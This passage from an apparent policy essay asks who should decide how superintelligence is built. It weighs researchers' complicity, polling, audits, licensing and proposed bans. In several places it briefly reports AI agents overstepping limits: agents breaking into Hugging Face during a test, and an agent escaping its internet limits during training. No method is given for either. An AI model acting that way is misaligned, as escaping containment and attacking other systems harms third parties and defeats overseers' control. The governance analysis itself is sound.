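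The usual defence of staying is that if the worried people leave, the unworried will build AI without them. Bernard Williams described a similar dilemma in 1973. In his story, George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, opposes chemical weapons but can get a job at a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, a much more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Someone who cares only about consequences would tell George to accept. Williams thought this ignored each person's special responsibility for what he himself does, which George would bear even if the other chemist would have done more harm.

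In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argued that people are accountable for a harm a group causes if they intentionally take part in what the group is doing, even if their own contribution makes no difference. Under this principle, an engineer who knowingly helps a company race to superintelligence shares responsibility for the race, and can't excuse himself by saying he is replaceable. A researcher who tests models for dangers has a better defence if he can publish bad results or stop a release. If executives can overrule him and use his tests to reassure the public, his position is closer to the engineer's.

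The claim that unworried researchers would replace those who quit is also weaker than it seems. Frontier labs employ many people who fear extinction, and those people have helped build the labs' models. To justify staying, they need to show that they have changed what their employer does, because worrying alone doesn't protect anyone. Some can point to a safeguard that works or a danger they found before release. Others may be contributing their skills without having much influence on the company.

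Researchers have more power as a large group than alone, when they are usually easy to replace. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, partly because some directors did not trust him. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within five days. The board had legal control of OpenAI, but the employees prevailed because there would have been almost no company left without them. They used this power to bring Altman back, but employees could make the same threat to support a demand about safety.

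### Have departures changed anything?

A few protests have changed how AI companies behave. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone video, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. In February 2025, a year before Sharma's resignation, Google removed that promise from its published principles. The deal that led Turner to leave came after that.

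Kokotajlo's refusal to sign also led OpenAI to change its exit terms within days of the first report about them. In both cases, people objected to something specific that the company could easily give up. Brockman likewise dropped his second political donation after employees complained about it.

The evidence that a departure has slowed work on a frontier model is much weaker. Altman and Amodei both backed a slowdown within days of Coxon's resignation, but Altman had already spoken of pacing AI in July, and OpenAI had paused some training in August. Coxon may have led the executives to act sooner, but no one has shown that he changed their plans.

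The departure that most affected the industry was probably the one that led to Anthropic. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) compares it with Coxon's departure. Anthropic's founders gained far more influence over AI safety than they would have had by retiring or writing letters, but they also created another frontier lab.

Researchers who want to slow development without starting another company would do better to act together. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" did not say they would stop work if nothing happened, but they could promise to stop under stated conditions. For example, 500 researchers at one lab might agree to stop improving its models if the company trained beyond a stated limit without an independent safety check. The promise would take effect only once all 500 had signed, so nobody would have to risk their career alone.

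The company could still try to replace them, and a rival might take the lead in the meantime. Researchers at several labs would therefore need to make similar promises. But a fixed limit would also help with the problem Hirschman described, because people who decide in advance what would make them leave are less likely to keep finding reasons to stay for one more model.

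## If not AI researchers, who should decide?

People who call AI researchers the wrong people to build AI may mean that the researchers can't do it safely, or that nobody gave them the right to expose the rest of the world to the danger. Even the most capable team could lack that right. Researchers who agreed to stop at a fixed limit, for example, would still be choosing that limit for everyone else.

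A Minnesota court distinguished the ability to do something from the right to do it in *Mohr v. Williams* (1905). Anna Mohr had agreed to an operation on her right ear. While she was unconscious, her surgeon found that her left ear was worse and skilfully operated on that one instead. The court held that this was assault and battery because she had not consented.

An AI company can't get consent from 8 billion people, and if every risk needed everyone's consent, nobody could run a railway. In 2003 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed an easier test, under which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. For example, drivers endanger pedestrians, but most pedestrians also use the roads, vote for the people who set the speed limits, and can claim compensation if a car hits them.

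AI does less well on this test. A farmer in Bolivia might benefit from a drug that AI discovers, but he has no vote on the law in California, and if AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to compensate him. In December Stuart Russell told the Associated Press that trying to build superintelligence was "comparable to playing Russian roulette", though AI developers would be risking other people's lives as well as their own. Even a vote in Washington would leave most of the people at risk without a say, because only about 4 per cent of them are American.

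### Who builds AI now

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in 2026, of which five are American, three are Chinese and one is French. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. Together with Google DeepMind, they employ about 26,000 people, or one in 300,000 worldwide, and most of those employees have no say in when a model is trained or released.

Data on the AI workforce are poor. In 2019 the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social consequences, reported that women made up 15 per cent of AI research staff at Facebook and 10 per cent at Google. No frontier lab seems to publish newer figures for the staff who build its models. The workforce is quite mixed by country of education. The think tank MacroPolo found that among leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, slightly more had taken their first degree in China than in the United States.

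Hardly anything is known about AI developers' training in ethics. Unlike doctors and civil engineers, they don't need a licence to practise. American licensing boards introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it six years later because so few people took it. Brief ethics instruction may not help much anyway. In a 2018 experiment, Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave students and professional programmers ethical dilemmas, and showed some of them their profession's code of ethics first. The code made no detectable difference to their answers, though reading a code involves much less than taking a course.

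Some critics think such a narrow group will overlook harms to other people. An editorial in Nature complained that talk of doomsday lets a "homogeneous group" of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, told the journal that letters from industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". In the best-known example of an overlooked harm, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, two Black women, tested software in 2018 that three companies were selling to guess a person's sex from a photograph. One program was wrong about 35 per cent of the time for darker-skinned women, while none was wrong more than 1 per cent of the time for lighter-skinned men.

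A more varied workforce would probably catch more faults like that one, but it might not think very differently about AI as a whole. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 American experts who had written for or presented at AI conferences. Of the men, 63 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 36 per cent of the women. The overall figure was 56 per cent, which implies that nearly three-quarters of the experts were men. If half had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50 per cent. Only 17 per cent of the public expected a positive effect, so balancing the sexes would close about a sixth of the gap between the experts and the public.

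Pew received too few answers from Black or Hispanic experts to make the same comparison by race. In any case, hiring a wider range of people mainly makes a company better at its work. A Bolivian engineer at OpenAI may notice something her colleagues miss, but Bolivians did not choose her to accept risks for them.

### What the public wants

In August 2024, Pew asked 5,410 American adults the same questions it asked the experts. While 76 per cent of the experts thought AI would benefit them personally, only 24 per cent of the public did. A majority of each group worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Among the experts, 60 per cent of those at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those in business.

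The public was uneasy about AI before the alarms of 2026. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults in late June, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the same share as in 2023, and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs had risen from 64 to 71 per cent in two years.

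Americans also have doubts about AI scientists. In February 2024 the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked half of a national panel about "scientists working on artificial intelligence" and the other half about "scientists", according to its *ASK Trust in Science Surveys 2023* (2024). Respondents saw the AI scientists more negatively. The center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, which summarises a 2025 paper, attributes this mainly to doubts about their prudence, especially a belief that their work was having unintended consequences. Opinions had not significantly improved a year later, although far more people were using AI. The surveys can't show whether respondents were picturing a professor or someone like Musk or Altman.

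Pollsters asked many more questions after Coxon resigned. Hendrix's *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026) collects the wording of several polls, including four from September and October. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports another poll, by Reuters and Ipsos.

| Poll (2026) | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
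| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should American AI companies do about the speed of development? | Stop 12%, slow down 43%, keep the pace 37%, speed up 7% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to 20 September | 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | Good 55%, bad 13% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the pace or go faster? | Stop 30%, slow down 47%, keep the pace 14%, go faster 5% |
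| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, not fast enough 8% |
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | Too quickly 71%, about right 21%, too slowly 1% |

Quinnipiac found 77 per cent in favour of stopping or slowing down, about a week after CBS found 55 per cent. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large, and opinion is unlikely to have moved so far in a week. Quinnipiac's wording probably explains much of the gap, because the phrase "until their safety can be evaluated" gives people a reason to choose those answers and suggests that the delay would be temporary.

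People want a slowdown, but CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans also think the United States must develop AI faster than China. In the Reuters poll, where people had to choose between safety and staying ahead, 73 per cent thought it more important to develop AI safely and 23 per cent thought it more important to stay ahead. These polls covered only Americans, who are about 4 per cent of humanity, and opinion differs elsewhere. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, but only 16 per cent of South Koreans were.

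It is less clear whom Americans would put in charge. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74 per cent have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In *Americans and AI 2026*, a February survey by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), 59 per cent had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Republicans were more sceptical of the government than Democrats in 2024 but are now less so, so some of this distrust probably depends on who is president.

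Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a May poll in which 54 per cent of voters said the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility for AI, and 51 per cent said the federal government should. There is more agreement that somebody should set limits. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91 per cent thought it at least somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 86 per cent would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

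### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could examine models months before release and watch training as it happened. METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face only after it was over, but an evaluator already on site might have seen the agents' messages accumulating.

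If Anthropic voluntarily let in outside evaluators, its executives would still make every decision. The evaluators could report a danger if their agreement with the company allowed it, but they couldn't stop a training run, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. By contrast, America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, pays them itself and can order a plant to shut down.

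There are also few people qualified to check on AI developers. Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation group METR, used to work at OpenAI. Her experience there presumably makes her better at finding problems, but it also means that the builders and the people who check on them come from the same small community and may share its blind spots.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Altman, Amodei, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that the single page commits each company to four layers of oversight:

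- Controls that monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent external auditor.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from both and oversees them.

If the companies keep to it, the accord goes further than embedded evaluators, because bad news would reach directors who can overrule the chief executive. But the accord is voluntary and says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it does not name a common auditor or a method of testing. The signers will meet to agree on standards themselves, which carries a legal risk, since plaintiffs have already sued AI companies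 under competition law for allegedly coordinating on pace.

The government has since become a little more demanding. In October Trump set up an interagency Super Intelligence Force and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. American intelligence agencies also examine frontier models before release, but TVW describes this as a voluntary partnership too.

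### Audits and licences

A law can make audits compulsory, as SB 315 will in Illinois from 2028. Tam's guide for AI businesses, *United States*, describes the Illinois audits as checks on compliance. Such an auditor can report that a company has broken the rules or ignored its own safety plan, but a company that follows a plan too weak for superintelligence may still pass.

Who hires an auditor can strongly affect how truthfully the auditor reports. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Under this system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully,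 and the factories they audited then polluted less. Neither embedded evaluators nor the accord's auditors have these protections so far, but a legislature could copy the Gujarat rules fairly cheaply.

The European Union already has stronger powers than Illinois will have. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model itself, and order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, a company doesn't need the commission's permission to release a model.

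The MONITOR Act, a US bill that Senator Adam Schiff proposed in the autumn, would require such permission. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system and group it with the draft SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

A licence would move the final decision from executives to officials who answer to an elected government, and who therefore have a better claim to make it, at least for Americans. But it could favour large companies over small ones, as critics of regulatory capture fear. A more basic weakness is that approval before release may come too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and another OpenAI agent got past its internet limits during training. If a company used an unreleased model to build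 a better one, a licence for release would not cover the step that Hubinger fears most, so the licence would also have to apply to training and internal use. The regulator would also need staff who understood frontier models, and the companies it regulated could pay them far more.

Congress may find it hard to pass any of these bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. Even if every Democrat voted to override, supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some might agree, since Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds interest in frontier rules in both parties. It also cites an exit poll in which 56 per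 cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

### A public project

Governments could also take over frontier development, alone or together. A national project would answer to voters instead of shareholders. It could keep working on safety without releasing a product, and it would end the race between companies in that country.

But public ownership doesn't make a project careful. In January 1986, engineers at a contractor warned NASA's managers that the seals on the space shuttle Challenger's boosters might fail in cold weather. The managers wanted to launch, the contractor gave way, and seven astronauts died. The Manhattan Project was publicly owned too, and its leaders easily ignored the scientists in Chicago. A national AI project might also provoke a rival one in China, and it would give a single government control of a very powerful technology.

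An international project would answer the objection about entitlement better, because it could give more countries a vote. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a body called MAGIC, which would be the only place allowed to develop advanced AI. The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer precedent for such proposals than CERN, the European physics laboratory people often compare them to. CERN had no commercial competitors, whereas MAGIC would have to displace companies such as Anthropic, whose share sale in November raised roughly fifty times CERN's annual budget. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States offered to hand atomic energy to an international authority, but the Soviet Union would not accept it.

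Either kind of project would need people who know how to train large models, and nearly all of them work for the current AI companies. They would have a new employer and new orders, but they still wouldn't know how to align a superintelligence.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery to resemble the population, who hear from experts over several weekends and then vote on recommendations. Ireland used one to consider its near-total ban on abortion. Its 99 citizens recommended a much more liberal law than many politicians expected, and 66 per cent of voters approved the change in a referendum in 2018.

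An assembly on AI could say how much risk people would accept for what benefit, a question on which engineers have no special authority, but it could not say whether a model was safe. A random group of 100 would also include people the industry rarely hears from. If a minority makes up 5 per cent of the population, the chance that a lottery picks none of its members is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. A lottery for the whole world would choose about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese people and 4 Americans. A global assembly of 100 people met to discuss climate change in 2021, but it had little visible effect on the UN summit it was meant to advise.

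The usual problem with citizens' assemblies is that they lack influence. In 2019 France convened 150 citizens to propose climate policies, and President Macron promised to pass their proposals on "without filter". He later rejected some, and his government weakened others. AI companies have so far put only smaller questions to the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on rules for how a chatbot should behave, but did not ask them whether to build more powerful models. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results.

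### A ban until scientists and the public agree

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that people could build it safely and controllably. Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and more than 100,000 others signed it, but the heads of the frontier labs did not.

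The statement's two conditions match the questions of ability and entitlement almost exactly, and none of the other alternatives requires both. Neither condition is close to being met. In AI Impacts' latest survey, half the researchers put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 10 per cent or more, and the public mostly wants AI to slow down. But the statement doesn't say who would measure consensus or how much agreement would be enough. If the scientists in question are mainly AI researchers, the public also could not have superintelligence until those researchers approved it.

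Some legislators are trying to turn the idea into law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 that would ban AI able to surpass human thinking and resist being shut down. It would also halt "advanced" AI until a new regulator had written rules. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68 per cent of likely voters, including 63 per cent of Republicans, supported the proposal in a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive firm, and 25 per cent opposed it. The British MP Alex Sobel has introduced a similar bill, according to NDTV.

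A ban on superintelligence would reduce the risk of extinction more than any of the other proposals if every country with large data centres enforced it. If only the United States did, development could continue elsewhere. Officials would also have to recognise a superintelligence before anyone finished building it. Developers can't reliably predict what a larger model will be able to do, so a workable law would probably have to limit something easier to measure, such as computing power. That limit would also stop some harmless models, and it would need revising as developers learned to build more capable models with less computing power.

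### The case for the present companies

The best reason to leave development with the present companies is that somebody else might do it worse. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got the three highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, though even those grades were poor. A law that stopped only those three could put a company with a failing grade in the lead. Having several companies also makes it harder for one organisation to dominate everybody, and Yann LeCun considers centralised control a greater danger than a machine takeover.

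Companies can also act faster than governments. OpenAI halted training within days of its agent's escape on 20 September, while Illinois' audits are more than a year away. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance defended working with the companies instead of regulating them when the accord was signed. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49 per cent of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 per cent in 2024, but someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has not agreed to superintelligence. The 51 per cent who don't use chatbots face the same danger.

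These arguments are mostly about ability. They are good reasons to let the companies keep doing the technical work, since nobody else is obviously better at it, but much weaker reasons to let them decide how much danger other people have to accept. Boeing builds airliners, but regulators decide how unlikely a catastrophic failure must be before Boeing can sell them.
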